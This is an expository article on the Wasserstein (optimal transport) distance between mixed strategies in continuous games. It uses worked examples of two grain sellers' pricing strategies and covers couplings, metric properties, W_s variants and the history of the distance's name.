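# The Wasserstein distance between mixed strategies

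## Games in which some actions are closer together than others

In game theory, a mixed strategy is a probability distribution over a player's actions. For example, a footballer who kicks each penalty left with probability 0.6 and right with probability 0.4 is playing a mixed strategy. The Wasserstein distance between two mixed strategies is the least average distance that probability has to be moved to turn the first into the second. The idea comes from optimal transport, the branch of mathematics that studies how to move a heap of earth into a new shape with the least work. The distance is useful in games where, unlike in the penalty example, some actions are closer together than others. Prices have an order and a spacing, so 4 is nearer to 5 than to 9, and the same is largely true of locations and amounts of money or time.

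Such games are common. *Multiple Oracle Algorithm to Solve Continuous Games* (Kroupa and Votroubek, 2021) mentions time, resources, positions in space and the parameters of classifiers (programs that sort inputs into categories) as things that players choose from a continuum. In the Colonel Blotto game, two commanders each divide an army among several battlefields, and an action is a list of shares that add up to 1. *Double Oracle Algorithm for Computing Equilibria in Continuous Games* (Adam, Horčík and colleagues, 2020) uses this game as a test case. *DiffNash* (2026) represents mixed strategies with diffusion models (the kind of neural network behind many image generators) and is meant for games in which players split a fixed budget or pick points in a bounded region.

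### Two sellers and their prices

A game consists of a set of players, each with a set of actions and a payoff function. The payoff function gives a number for every combination of the players' actions. The players choose at the same time, and the games here always have finitely many players.

A seller and a rival offer the same grain at prices x and y, each anywhere from 0 to 10. Buyers want 20 tonnes in all. At equal prices each merchant sells 10 tonnes, and every unit of price difference moves one tonne of sales to the cheaper merchant. The seller therefore sells 10 + y − x tonnes and, ignoring costs, earns x(10 + y − x), while the rival earns y(10 + x − y).

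To say that two prices are close, one needs a metric, which is a function d that gives each pair of actions a distance. The distance must be zero exactly when the two actions are the same, it must be the same in both directions, and going through a third action must never be shorter than going directly. A set with such a function is called a metric space. For prices, the obvious choice is d(x, y) = |x − y|, which puts 4 and 5 at distance 1 and 4 and 9 at distance 5. This distance between single actions is called the ground metric, because the distance between mixed strategies is defined in terms of it.

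Sometimes a game comes without a ground metric. Vrieze (1976), in *Non-cooperative countable-person games with compact action spaces*, followed Wald and Takahashi in building one from the payoffs. He adds up all the players' payoffs with weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. The distance between two actions of one player is the largest change that switching between them can make to this sum, over all possible actions of the other players. He merges actions at distance zero into one. For the two merchants, with the seller counted first, the distance is 8 between 4 and 5, and 30 between 4 and 9. The scale is different, but 5 is still closer to 4 than 9 is. Which metric to use remains a modelling choice, and everything later depends on it.

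The action set should also be compact, which means that every sequence of actions has a subsequence converging to an action in the set. The prices from 0 to 10 form a compact set, but the prices from 0 up to but excluding 10 do not, because the sequence 9, 9.9, 9.99 and so on converges to 10, which is excluded. Payoffs should be continuous, so that small changes in the actions make small changes in the payoffs. *Characterization and Computation of Equilibria in Infinite Games* (Stein, 2007) gives a one-player example in which a discontinuous payoff leaves the player with no best choice. The player picks a number s from 0 to 1 and receives s, except that picking exactly 1 gives 0. Whatever the player picks, some other number below 1 would give more.

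*Separable and Low-Rank Continuous Games* (Stein, Ozdaglar and Parrilo, 2007) defines a continuous game as one with finitely many players, each of whom has a nonempty compact metric space of actions and a continuous payoff function. The grain market is a continuous game, but it would not be if all 20 tonnes went to the cheaper merchant however small the gap, because the payoffs would then jump where the prices cross. Economists call that version Bertrand competition, and *Approximability of Infinite Games* (Dilmé, 2023) treats it as one of a large class of discontinuous games. Every finite game is a continuous game, as Stein points out, because one can put every two distinct actions at the same distance, which makes any payoff function continuous.

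### Mixed strategies as functions on sets

When a player has m actions, a mixed strategy is a vector of m probabilities that sum to 1. A vector like this can't describe a seller who draws a price uniformly between 0 and 10, because each single price has probability zero. Each price also has probability zero under a smooth distribution that leans towards high prices, so a list of these probabilities would be all zeros for both. We can distinguish the two distributions by the probabilities they give to *sets* of prices. Under the uniform distribution, a price between 4 and 5 has probability 1/10 and a price between 6 and 9 has probability 3/10.

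A mixed strategy over infinitely many actions is a function on sets of actions rather than a vector of fixed length. This function is called a Borel probability measure and is usually written μ or ν. It gives a probability to every set that can be built from open sets by taking complements and countable unions, which includes any set of prices a person is likely to describe. The whole action set X has probability 1, and the probability of a union of countably many disjoint sets is the sum of their probabilities. P(X) is the set of all such measures on X.

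A pure action x fits in as the measure that plays x with probability 1, the Dirac measure δ_x. With its help one can write down three strategies for the seller:

- A = ½δ_4 + ½δ_9, which charges 4 or 9 with equal probability;
- B = ½δ_5 + ½δ_9, which charges 5 or 9 with equal probability;
- C = δ_9, which always charges 9.

The support of a mixed strategy is the smallest closed set of actions that it plays with probability 1. A has support {4, 9}, C has support {9}, and the uniform strategy has the whole interval as its support. In some games, players can reach equilibrium only by using strategies with infinite support. Stein, Ozdaglar and Parrilo recall a zero-sum game (one player's gain is the other's loss) that Gross constructed, with payoffs that are ratios of polynomials, in which the only equilibrium has both players use the Cantor measure. That measure spreads probability over an infinite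 set of points that contains no interval, and gives each point probability zero.

In *All Games Have Equilibria*, Khan, Pedersen and Stinchcombe (2026) model randomised play with probabilities that need to add up only over finitely many disjoint sets, rather than over countably many as Borel measures require. Every game with bounded payoffs then has an equilibrium, with no metric or continuity needed. They object that, as finite models grow towards an infinite game, the Borel model can lose distinctions that matter to the payoffs. They also prove that the two models yield the same equilibrium payoffs in compact games with continuous payoffs, so the choice between them has little practical effect there.

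### Expected payoffs and equilibria

Players who randomise do so independently, each with a private die. If the seller plays μ and the rival plays ν, a player with payoff function u expects

U(μ, ν) = ∫∫ u(x, y) dμ(x) dν(y),

the average payoff over independent draws of x and y. For strategies with finite support, the integral is a plain sum: multiply each payoff by the probabilities of the two actions and add. Say the rival charges 8. The rival then earns 8(2 + x), which is 48 if the seller charges 4, 56 at a price of 5, and 88 at 9. Against A the rival expects (48 + 88)/2 = 68, against B it is 72 and against C it is 88.

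A best response is an action that maximises a player's expected payoff given what the others play. Considering single actions is enough, since a mixture earns an average of what its actions earn and no average exceeds the largest of them. Against a seller whose price averages m, the rival expects y(10 + m − y), and the best response is (10 + m)/2. That comes to 8.25 against A, 8.5 against B and 9.5 against C. (With this simple payoff the rival cares only about the average price. Most games are less forgiving.)

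A Nash equilibrium is a profile of strategies, one for each player, in which nobody can gain by changing strategy alone. In an ε-equilibrium, nobody can gain more than ε this way. For the merchants, the only Nash equilibrium is for both to charge 10. If both charge 9 instead, each earns 90, and the best either can do alone is to charge 9.5 and earn 90.25. So (9, 9) is a 0.25-equilibrium.

The merchants have no reason to randomise in equilibrium, but players in some other games do. Adam and colleagues study a zero-sum game in which two players choose x and y between −1 and 1, and the first receives 5xy − 2x² − 2xy² − y from the second. At x = 0.2 the terms 5xy and −y cancel, leaving −0.08 − 0.4y², which the second player can minimise by choosing either 1 or −1. If the second player always chose 1, the first would do better by moving away from 0.2. If the second player instead chooses 1 with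 probability 0.78 and −1 with probability 0.22, then 0.2 is the first player's best response, and the two strategies form an equilibrium. Glicksberg (1952), in *A Further Generalization of the Kakutani Fixed Point Theorem*, proved that every continuous game has an equilibrium in mixed strategies.

### Which is closer to A?

In the seller example, most people would say B is more like A than C is. Both differ from A half of the time, but B differs by one unit of price and C by five.

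Lists of probabilities do not show that A is closer to B than to C, because they do not record that 4 is close to 5 and far from 9. Over the prices 4, 5 and 9, in that order, A is (½, 0, ½), B is (0, ½, ½) and C is (0, 0, 1). Changing A into B moves probability ½ from 4 to 5, and changing A into C moves probability ½ from 4 to 9. The Euclidean distance between the vectors is about 0.71 in both cases. The total variation distance, which is the largest difference in the probability that two strategies give to the same set of prices, is ½ in both cases. Any other distance that depends only on the differences between the probabilities and treats the prices alike will also be equal in the two cases, because swapping the labels 5 and 9 turns one set of differences into the other.

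Kroupa and Votroubek stress that even strategies with finite support should be read as functions on the whole action set, not as vectors with a fixed dimension, because only then can a comparison take the distances between actions into account. The Wasserstein distance uses these distances directly. Turning A into B means moving half of the probability from 4 to 5, an average distance of 0.5. Turning A into C means moving that half from 4 to 9, an average distance of 2.5.

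### What a distance between strategies is for

The Wasserstein distance can measure an algorithm's progress towards equilibrium. Adam and colleagues ran two methods on the same game, in which each player chooses an action from an interval. Their double oracle algorithm arrived at a strategy for the first player with four actions in its support. Fictitious play, an older method in which players keep responding to the record of past play, seemed to tend towards a continuous distribution with peaks at those four actions. The two strategies look similar when plotted, but an action-by-action comparison misses this because a continuous distribution gives each of the four actions probability zero. A distance that accounts for the spacing of actions can measure how similar they are. Kroupa and Votroubek, whose algorithm extends the double oracle method to any number of players and to games that are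 not zero-sum, track its approach to equilibrium in Wasserstein distance for this sort of reason.

People rarely play exactly as predicted. *Strategically Robust Game Theory via Optimal Transport* (Lanzetti, Fricker and colleagues, 2025) lists limited information, limited computing power and bounded rationality among the causes, often several at once. If the rival expects A and charges 8.25, but the seller plays B, the rival earns about 0.06 less than from a best response. If the seller plays C, the rival earns about 1.56 less, a loss 25 times as large. A rival who wants protection against play near A therefore needs a measure of distance that puts B closer to A than C is.

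The third use concerns finite models of infinite games. Economists often treat payments as continuous although real ones come in whole cents, and Dilmé warns that an equilibrium of the continuous game need not be a limit of equilibria of the finite ones. Programmers replace a continuum of actions with a grid, and Stein explains why this works for continuous games. Because the payoffs are continuous and the action sets compact, there is some δ such that a player who shifts an action by less than δ changes the payoff by less than ε, whatever the others do. Compactness also gives a finite grid with a point within δ of every action. In an equilibrium of the game played on the grid, a player gains nothing by moving to another grid action, and gains less than ε by moving to an action off the grid, because a grid action within δ of it gives almost the same payoff. So the grid equilibrium is an ε-equilibrium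 of the full game. *Equilibrium Learning in Unbounded Stochastic Games with Gaussian Transitions* (2026) relies on a similar result for games in which play moves from one state to another.

In the merchants' game, for example, (9, 9) is an exact equilibrium if prices must be whole numbers, because against 9, prices of 9 and 10 both earn 90 and no other whole price earns more. On the full range of prices, (9, 9) is the 0.25-equilibrium found above. If prices may be in hundredths, (9.99, 9.99) is an equilibrium, and on the full range a merchant could gain at most 0.000025 by changing price. As the grid gets finer, these equilibria approach the full-range equilibrium, (10, 10).

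To state this for mixed strategies, one has to put the strategies of all these games in one space. *Learning Against Nature* (2026) studies a decision-maker's game against Nature in which the strategies of successive games do not belong to a common space, so they need embedding in the strategy space of the limit game before one can say that the equilibria converge. For the merchants, a mixed strategy on whole-number prices is a vector of length 11 and one on hundredths is a vector of length 1,001, so one cannot be subtracted from the other. As measures on the interval from 0 to 10, both belong to the same set P(X), together with the strategies of the continuous game.

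## Couplings and the definition of the Wasserstein distance

We got the figures 0.5 and 2.5 for the seller's strategies by moving probability in the most obvious way. To turn A into B, we moved the half at price 4 to 5 and left the half at 9 in place. We could also turn A into B by moving the half at 4 to 9 and the half at 9 to 5, but the average distance would be greater. To define the least average distance, we need an exact description of all the ways to turn one strategy into another.

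### Tables with fixed totals

A plan for turning A into B fits in a table. The rows are the prices that A plays, the columns are the prices that B plays, and each cell holds the probability that goes from the row's price to the column's price. For the obvious plan the table looks like this:

| from A \ to B | 5 | 9 | total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | ½ | 0 | ½ |
| 9 | 0 | ½ | ½ |
| total | ½ | ½ | 1 |

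Each row must add up to the probability that A gives to its price, because all of that probability has to end up at some price. Each column must add up to the probability that B gives to its price. The cells are never negative and add up to 1, so the table is a probability distribution on pairs of prices. A marginal is the distribution of one member of the pair, ignoring the other. The row totals are the first marginal, A, and the column totals are the second, B.

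With infinitely many actions, sets take the place of rows and columns. A coupling of μ and ν is a Borel probability measure π on the set X × X of pairs of actions, such that

π(E × X) = μ(E) and π(X × F) = ν(F)

for all Borel sets of actions E and F. The symbol Π(μ, ν) stands for the set of all couplings of μ and ν.

Villani (2006), in *Optimal transport, old and new*, gives an equivalent condition that is often easier to use. A distribution π is a coupling of μ and ν if and only if, for any two integrable functions φ and ψ of a single action, the average of φ(x) + ψ(y) under π equals the average of φ under μ plus the average of ψ under ν. So a sum of this kind has the same average under every coupling. For example, the mean price is 6.5 under A and 7 under B, so the average of y − x is 0.5 however the prices are paired. The average of |y − x| can depend on the pairing, because |y − x| cannot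 in general be written as a function of x plus a function of y.

At least one coupling always exists, because we can draw x from μ and y from ν independently. This is the product coupling, given by π(E × F) = μ(E)ν(F). For A and B it puts ¼ in every cell of the table. Villani remarks that it can hardly be called a coupling, because knowing x gives no information about y. At the other extreme are couplings in which x determines y, so that y = T(x) for some function T. The table above shows one of these, with T(4) = 5 and T(9) = 9.

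Such a function doesn't always exist. Sending every price to 9 turns A into C, but no function turns C into A, because C has all its probability at 9 and a function can send 9 to only one price. A coupling can split that probability and send half of it to 4.

### The definition

The Wasserstein distance between μ and ν is

W_1(μ, ν) = min ∫ d(x, y) dπ(x, y), over all π in Π(μ, ν).

Here d is the ground metric, the distance between single actions. The integral is the average of d(x, y) when the pair (x, y) has distribution π. For strategies with finite support, it is the sum, over all cells of the table, of the cell's probability times the distance between its row action and its column action. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest such average over all couplings.

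For any number s of at least 1, there is a variant that averages the s-th power of the distance and then takes the s-th root:

W_s(μ, ν) = (min ∫ d(x, y)^s dπ(x, y))^(1/s).

The root returns the result to the units of d, so W_2 between two pricing strategies is an amount of money, not money squared. *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* (Peyré, 2025) defines W_s on a larger class of spaces, including the whole real line, and therefore excludes measures with so much probability far away that the average would be infinite. On a compact action set, the distance between two actions is at most the diameter D, the largest distance in the set, so every mixed strategy qualifies and W_s between any two is at most D.

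### Every coupling of A and B

A and B are simple enough that one can write down all their couplings. Let t be the probability that goes from 4 to 5. The rest of the half at 4 must go to 9. Price 5 needs ½ in total, so the missing ½ − t must come from 9, and that leaves t to stay at 9. One number fixes the whole table:

| move | distance | probability |
|---|---|---|
| 4 to 5 | 1 | t |
| 4 to 9 | 5 | ½ − t |
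| 9 to 5 | 4 | ½ − t |
| 9 to 9 | 0 | t |

No probability can be negative, so t runs from 0 to ½. The average distance is

t + 5(½ − t) + 4(½ − t) = 4.5 − 8t.

The expected distance is 4.5 at t = 0, where all the probability crosses over, and 2.5 at t = ¼, which is the product coupling. It is smallest at t = ½, the obvious plan, so W_1(A, B) = 0.5.

The 8 in this formula is the distance saved by one exchange. Suppose a plan sends some probability from 4 to 9 and the same amount from 9 to 5. These moves cover 5 + 4 = 9 units of distance. Sending the first amount to 5 and leaving the second at 9 puts the same probability at each price and covers only 1. Villani explains the general principle with bakeries that deliver bread to cafés. If a bakery serves a distant café, the planner can redirect one basket to a nearer café, redirect a basket that was going there to a third, and so on, until some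 basket goes to the café that lost the first. If a plan is optimal, no such cycle can reduce its total distance. The converse is less obvious, since a completely different plan might still be better, but it holds whenever the cost is continuous, as a metric is.

The mean prices differ by 0.5, so the average of y − x has absolute value 0.5 under every coupling. The average of |y − x| is at least this large, so the obvious plan, which achieves 0.5, is optimal.

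All of C's probability is at 9, so the only coupling of A and C sends all of A's probability there. No minimisation is needed, and W_1(A, C) is the 2.5 found earlier. Similarly, W_1(B, C) = ½ · 4 = 2.

W_2 uses the squared distances 1, 25 and 16 in place of 1, 5 and 4. Their average is t + 25(½ − t) + 16(½ − t) = 20.5 − 40t, which is again smallest at t = ½, where it equals 0.5. So W_2(A, B) = √0.5, or about 0.71. For A and C the average squared distance is 12.5, so W_2(A, C) = √12.5, or about 3.54.

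### Why some coupling achieves the minimum

The definition uses "min", so some coupling must attain the smallest average distance. We found such a coupling for A and B. In general there are infinitely many couplings and no formula for the best one, but a minimum still exists because the action set is compact and the metric is continuous. The average distance therefore cannot get ever closer to a number that no coupling reaches.

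Take a sequence of couplings π_1, π_2, … whose average distances approach the lower limit. Since X is a compact metric space, so is the space X × X of pairs of actions. By a standard theorem, some subsequence of the couplings therefore converges weakly to a probability measure π on X × X, meaning that the average of every continuous function under the couplings in the subsequence converges to its average under π. It remains to check that π is a coupling and that its average distance equals the lower limit.

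The limit π is a coupling of μ and ν. A continuous function of x alone has the same average under every π_k as under μ, so it has that average under π too. These averages determine a measure, so the first marginal of π is μ. The same argument with functions of y shows that the second marginal is ν.

The limit π also attains the smallest possible average distance. The metric d is continuous on X × X, so the average distance under the couplings in the sequence converges to the average distance under π. The power d^s is also continuous, so the same argument works for W_s. Villani proves existence without compactness, for any complete metric space with a countable dense subset, and for costs that may jump upwards or be infinite. Without compactness, he has to show that no probability escapes to infinity along the sequence.

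The argument would fail if plans had to be functions. Villani gives an example in the plane, which one can read as a game whose actions are locations. Strategy μ picks a point uniformly on a vertical segment of length 2. Strategy ν picks uniformly from two copies of that segment, one shifted a unit to the left and the other a unit to the right. Every point of the middle segment is at distance at least 1 from the copies, so every plan has a transport cost of at least 1. The plan that sends half of the probability at each point straight left and half straight right has a cost of exactly 1. A function must send each point to a single side. It can send thin strips alternately left and right, stretching each one to fill the gaps, and its cost approaches 1 as the strips get thinner. It cannot reach 1, because a plan with that cost moves probability only horizontally and so must split the probability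 at almost every point between the two sides.

There can be more than one optimal coupling. Suppose a seller who charges 4 or 5 with equal probability changes to 5 or 6 with equal probability. One coupling raises every price by 1, and another leaves 5 alone and raises 4 to 6. Both have an average distance of 1, as does every mixture of the two, so all of them are optimal for W_1. Only the first is optimal for W_2, because its average squared distance is 1 and the second's is 2.

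### The distance is a metric

To be a metric, W_1 must meet the same conditions for strategies as d does for actions, and it needs the minimum to do so. If we instead drew one price from each strategy independently and averaged the distance between them, A would be at distance 2.5 from itself rather than 0, because two independent draws from A differ half of the time, and by 5 when they do.

The Wasserstein distance is symmetric. Swapping the members of each pair turns a coupling of μ and ν into a coupling of ν and μ with the same average distance, so the two minima are equal.

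The distance from μ to itself is zero, since the coupling that always pairs an action with itself costs nothing. Conversely, suppose W_1(μ, ν) = 0. Some coupling achieves the minimum, so under that coupling the average of d(x, y) is 0. A distance is never negative, so x = y with probability 1. Two random actions that are equal with probability 1 have the same distribution, and therefore μ = ν. (This is one place where it matters that the minimum exists.)

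The triangle inequality, the condition that a detour through a third strategy is never shorter, takes more work. Let μ, ν and ρ be three strategies, with an optimal coupling π of μ and ν and an optimal coupling σ of ν and ρ. The first moves probability from μ to ν and the second from ν to ρ, but neither by itself says what goes from μ to ρ. Mathematicians solve this by *gluing* the two couplings along ν, the marginal that they share. For strategies with finite support, give the path from x through y to z the probability

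π(x, y) σ(y, z) / ν(y),

or zero if ν(y) = 0. In other words, draw y from ν, and then draw x and z independently of each other, x from the probability that arrives at y and z from the probability that leaves it. Summed over z, the values σ(y, z) make ν(y), which cancels the denominator and leaves π(x, y). Summed over x, the formula leaves σ(y, z) in the same way. So the pair (x, y) still has distribution π, and the pair (y, z) still has distribution σ.

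With infinitely many actions, every single action may have probability zero, and then one can't divide by ν(y). One uses the conditional distributions of x given y and of z given y instead, and Peyré's proof relies on the space being complete and separable to guarantee that they exist. Compact metric spaces have both properties.

Now ignore y. The pair (x, z) has marginals μ and ρ, so it is a coupling of the two, though perhaps not the best one. On every path, d(x, z) ≤ d(x, y) + d(y, z). Taking averages gives

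W_1(μ, ρ) ≤ average of d(x, z) ≤ average of d(x, y) + average of d(y, z) = W_1(μ, ν) + W_1(ν, ρ).

The three pricing strategies show how much a detour can add to the distance. To go from A to B through C, the first plan moves all the probability to 9, and the second moves half of it back to 5. At 9, the probability that came from 4 mixes with the probability that was already there, so gluing the plans gives each of the four paths from {4, 9} to {5, 9} probability ¼. Without the stop at 9, this is the product coupling of A and B, which moves probability an average distance of 2.5. The detour has length 2.5 + 2 = 4.5, while the direct distance is 0.5. Going from A to C through B adds nothing, because 0.5 + 2 = 2.5, which is the direct distance from A to C.

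The triangle inequality is usually proved by gluing couplings. *A Duality-Based Proof of the Triangle Inequality for the Wasserstein Distances* (2023) avoids couplings by using a second formula for the distance, which replaces the minimum over couplings with a maximum over functions.

### What changes for other exponents

For W_s, symmetry and the zero condition hold for the same reasons as before. The triangle inequality needs one more step, because the average of a power of a sum is generally not the sum of the averages of the powers. By Minkowski's inequality, the s-th root of the average of (u + v)^s is at most the s-th root of the average of u^s plus the s-th root of the average of v^s, for any nonnegative random u and v. Taking u = d(x, y) and v = d(y, z) on the glued paths gives the triangle inequality.

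The root in the definition is necessary for the triangle inequality. Without it, for s = 2, the strategies that always charge 4 and always charge 6 would be at distance 4, although each would be at distance 1 from the strategy that always charges 5.

On a space with diameter D, Peyré proves inequalities that for W_1 and W_s become

W_1 ≤ W_s ≤ D^((s−1)/s) · W_1^(1/s).

The first inequality holds because, under any coupling, the average distance is at most the s-th root of the average s-th power of the distance. The second holds because d^s = d^(s−1) · d is at most D^(s−1) · d. For prices from 0 to 10 and s = 2, the upper bound is √(10 W_1). If W_1(A, B) = 0.5, then W_2(A, B) lies between 0.5 and 2.24, and its actual value is 0.71.

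The upper bound is exact when all the probability that moves goes the full width of the space. If one strategy always charges 0 and another charges 10 once in 10,000 times and 0 otherwise, W_1 between them is 0.001 and W_2 is 0.1, a hundred times as much. The ratio grows without limit as the deviation becomes rarer, so no constant multiple of W_1 bounds W_2. Still, if either distance shrinks to zero along a sequence of strategies, so does the other.

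The choice of s can change which of two strategies is closer to a third. For example, the W_1 distance from C, which always charges 9, is 1 to a strategy that always charges 8 and 0.8 to one that charges 9 with probability 0.9 and 1 with probability 0.1, so the second is closer. The W_2 distances are 1 and about 2.53, so the first is closer. The order changes because W_2 squares distances, which gives more weight to the rare gap of 8 between the prices 9 and 1. Villani's rule of thumb is that W_1 is more flexible and easier to bound, while W_2 better reflects the geometry of the space. For games, another reason to start with W_1 is its direct link to expected payoffs.

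### A coupling is not something the players do

In game theory, a joint distribution over pairs of actions usually describes two players whose actions depend on each other, for example because both watch the same traffic light, or because a mediator draws a pair of actions and privately tells each player one of them. Game theorists call this a correlated strategy. A coupling in the definition of W_1 is also a joint distribution over pairs of actions, but both actions belong to one player, and they come from two candidate strategies of which that player uses at most one. For example, a coupling of a seller's pricing strategies A and B pairs prices from A with prices from B, but a seller who plays B draws no price from A, and the rival's price is not involved.

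A coupling and a correlated strategy are easy to confuse in the grain market, because both merchants choose prices from 0 to 10 and the same table can represent either. If we read the optimal coupling of A and B as a correlated strategy, with the seller's price in the rows and the rival's in the columns, the merchants charge (4, 5) half of the time and (9, 9) the other half. The seller earns 44 or 90, for an average of 67. But if the seller plays A and the rival plays B independently, all four pairs of prices are equally likely, and the seller's average is (44 + 60 + 54 + 90)/4 = 62. This expected payoff does not depend on which coupling is used to measure the distance between A and B.

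Couplings are used to compare strategies and do not change the rules of the game, so players still randomise independently. Players do not carry out the "transport" either, so W_1(A, B) = 0.5 does not mean that a seller pays 0.5 to switch from A to B.

### From earthworks to Wasserstein

The French geometer Gaspard Monge posed the first version of the problem in a 1781 memoir on *déblais* (soil that workers dig out) and *remblais* (soil that they build with). Given where the soil came from and where it had to go, he wanted the assignment that minimized the total of mass times distance. In modern terms, he was looking for the best function from one place to the other, which sends all the soil at a given point to a single destination.

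Leonid Kantorovich came to the transport problem from economic planning. According to Villani, a laboratory consulted him in 1938 about an optimisation problem. He recognised it as one of a whole class and developed the tools of linear programming to solve them. He shared the 1975 Nobel prize in economics with Tjalling Koopmans. Vershik's *Kantorovich Metric* traces the transport problem to a 1942 note, in which Kantorovich stated it for a general compact metric space as the now-standard minimum over joint measures. He noticed the connection with Monge only some years later. A related paper with Mark Gavurin, on solving the finite version, was not published until 1949 because of Soviet censorship of work that touched on economics. In the late 1950s Kantorovich and his student Gennadii Rubinshtein turned the distance into a norm on differences of measures, and many people still call W_1 the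 Kantorovich–Rubinstein distance.

The distance got its present name later. Leonid Vasershtein used W_1 in a 1969 paper on random processes that describe large systems of automata, and the next year Roland Dobrushin called it the "Vasershtein distance". The German-looking spelling "Wasserstein" became standard in English, along with the letter W. Vasershtein himself signs as "Vaserstein", and his web page for *Markov processes on product of spaces* lists four other spellings.

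Historians dislike the name "Wasserstein distance". Villani points out that Vasershtein was interested only in the case s = 1 and that several people had found these distances before him. Corrado Gini had defined W_1 for discrete distributions on the line in 1914. C. L. Mallows brought W_2 into statistics in 1972, so some statisticians call W_2 the Mallows metric. Computer scientists often say "earth mover's distance". Vershik, who was close to Kantorovich and Rubinshtein in the 1950s, argues for "Kantorovich metric" and recalls explaining for years that other people's metrics were special cases of it. In the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Wasserstein metric*, Ludger Rüschendorf jokes that a fair name would need five surnames, and he prefers "minimal L_p-metric". Villani considers "Wasserstein" unfair but kept it because it at least credits somebody and most researchers in his field already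 used it.

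## How the distance extends the distance between pure actions

The Wasserstein distance is built from the distance d between single actions, and it equals d when each strategy plays only one action. For example, a seller who always charges 4 and a seller who always charges 5 are 1 apart.

### Pure strategies keep their distances

Let π be a coupling of the pure strategies δ_x and δ_y. Its marginals require that the first action of the pair is x with probability 1 and the second is y with probability 1. Both then happen together with probability 1, so π puts all its probability on the single pair (x, y). There is no other coupling and nothing to minimise:

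W_s(δ_x, δ_y) = (d(x, y)^s)^(1/s) = d(x, y), for every s.

*Free Complete Wasserstein Algebras* (Mardare, Panangaden and Plotkin, 2018) uses this argument to show that sending each action x to δ_x is an isometric embedding, so P(X) contains a copy of the action set with every distance unchanged. For the seller, this copy is a straight segment of length 10 inside the much larger space of pricing strategies.

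Banakh (1995) adds in *Topology of Probability Measure Spaces, II* that the set of pure strategies is closed in the space of mixed strategies, so a sequence of pure strategies can converge only to a pure strategy. The greatest possible distance between two pricing strategies, randomised or not, is 10, and only "always 0" and "always 10" are that far apart.

Kroupa and Votroubek call this preservation of distances a very natural property. Total variation does not have this property, because it assigns distance 1 to any two different pure strategies, whether the prices are 4 and 5 or 0 and 10.

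### The distance to a pure strategy

If only one of the strategies is pure, there is still just one coupling, as there was for A and C. For any μ, therefore,

W_1(μ, δ_y) = ∫ d(x, y) dμ(x),

the expected distance from y of an action drawn from μ. For W_s, take the s-th root of the expected s-th power instead.

For a price p from 4 to 9, the W_1 distance from A is ½(p − 4) + ½(9 − p) = 2.5, so these prices are all equally close to A, and no pure strategy is closer. Under W_2, the closest price is the average, 6.5, at distance 2.5, while 4 and 9 are 3.54 away. In general, the prices closest to μ are its medians under W_1 and its mean under W_2. The W_2 distance from μ to the nearest pure strategy is therefore its standard deviation, which measures how random the pricing strategy is.

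The formula for the W_1 distance from a mixed strategy μ to a pure action is linear in μ. Suppose a seller tosses a fair coin each morning and plays A on heads and B on tails. Over many days, the seller charges 4 a quarter of the time, 5 a quarter of the time, and 9 half of the time. The distance to "always 9" is 5/4 + 4/4 = 2.25, midway between A's 2.5 and B's 2. Banakh proves that the distance to a pure action averages in this way for any lottery over mixed strategies.

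### Mixing and moving

There are two quite different ways to be between the actions 0 and 1. A player can randomise equally over both, or can play ½. By the formula above, the distance between these strategies is

W_1(½δ_0 + ½δ_1, δ_½) = ½ · ½ + ½ · ½ = 0.5,

which is half of the distance between 0 and 1 themselves. The other W_s agree, because every draw from the first strategy is exactly ½ away from the second.

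Under W_1, one shortest path from δ_0 to δ_1 moves the action, passing through δ_t as t goes from 0 to 1. Another moves probability from action 0 to action 1, passing through (1 − t)δ_0 + tδ_1. At each t, both strategies are at distance t from δ_0 and 1 − t from δ_1, but they are 2t(1 − t) from each other. They are furthest apart at t = 0.5, where each is 0.5 from δ_0, from δ_1 and from the other.

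The difference matters to an opponent. Suppose a rival tries to guess the seller's price and earns 1 minus the size of the error. If the seller always charges ½, the rival can guess ½ and earn 1, but if the seller tosses a coin to choose between 0 and 1, every guess from 0 to 1 earns ½ on average.

Moving requires actions in between, and a player restricted to whole numbers has none between 0 and 1. Mixing is always possible. Borsoni (2025), in *Metric Convex Extensions and Optimal Transport on Classical and Quantum Structures*, shows that it always traces a shortest path for W_1, even between strategies that are themselves mixed. To turn μ into (1 − t)μ + tν, one can leave a share 1 − t of the probability alone and send the rest to ν along an optimal coupling. This costs tW_1(μ, ν). In the same way, getting from there to ν costs at most (1 − t)W_1(μ, ν). By the triangle inequality the two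 distances must add up to at least W_1(μ, ν), so neither can be smaller than its bound, and

W_1(μ, (1 − t)μ + tν) = t W_1(μ, ν).

For example, a seller who plays A on half of the days and C on the others is 1.25 from each.

### Rare large deviations and sure small ones

With a pure strategy at each end, the last formula says that W_1(δ_x, (1 − t)δ_x + tδ_y) = t d(x, y). A player who means to play x but plays y with probability t is at a distance of the probability times the size of the slip. For the other exponents, the average s-th power is t d(x, y)^s, and taking the root gives

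W_s(δ_x, (1 − t)δ_x + tδ_y) = t^(1/s) d(x, y).

Suppose a seller charges 9 but charges 4 by mistake 1% of the time. Under W_1, this strategy is 0.05 from "always 9", the same distance as "always 8.95". Under W_2, the distance is 0.5, the same as for "always 8.5".

Under W_s, a slip of size a with probability t is as far from the intended action as a sure shift of size b when t = (b/a)^s. For example, a slip of 5 units matches a sure shift of 1 unit if its probability is 1/5 under W_1, 1/25 under W_2 or 1/125 under W_3. As s grows, the slip's distance a·t^(1/s) approaches a, so in the limit any slip with positive probability counts at its full size. W_1 therefore suits a player who cares about average deviations, while a larger s suits a player whom a single extreme action could ruin.

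Under W_2, mixing is no longer a shortest route from δ_0 to δ_1. The strategy ½δ_0 + ½δ_1 is about 0.71 from each of them, so the two legs of the route through it total about 1.41, while δ_0 and δ_1 are only 1 apart. The distance from δ_0 grows fastest at first. Moving 1% of the probability from 0 to 1 gives a strategy 0.1 from δ_0, and moving 25% gives one 0.5 away.

### W_1 is the largest convex extension

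Since every W_s agrees with d on pure strategies, d alone does not determine the distance between mixed ones. One more requirement narrows the choice. Imagine two sellers who watch the same biased coin, which lands heads with probability t. On heads the first plays μ and the second ν, and on tails they play μ′ and ν′. It is reasonable to ask that the distance between their overall strategies be at most the average of the distances on heads and on tails. A metric κ on mixed strategies with this property is *convex*:

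κ(tμ + (1 − t)μ′, tν + (1 − t)ν′) ≤ t κ(μ, ν) + (1 − t) κ(μ′, ν′).

This is Banakh's definition. *Linearly rigid metric spaces and the embedding problem* calls a convex metric "compatible" if it agrees with d on pure strategies.

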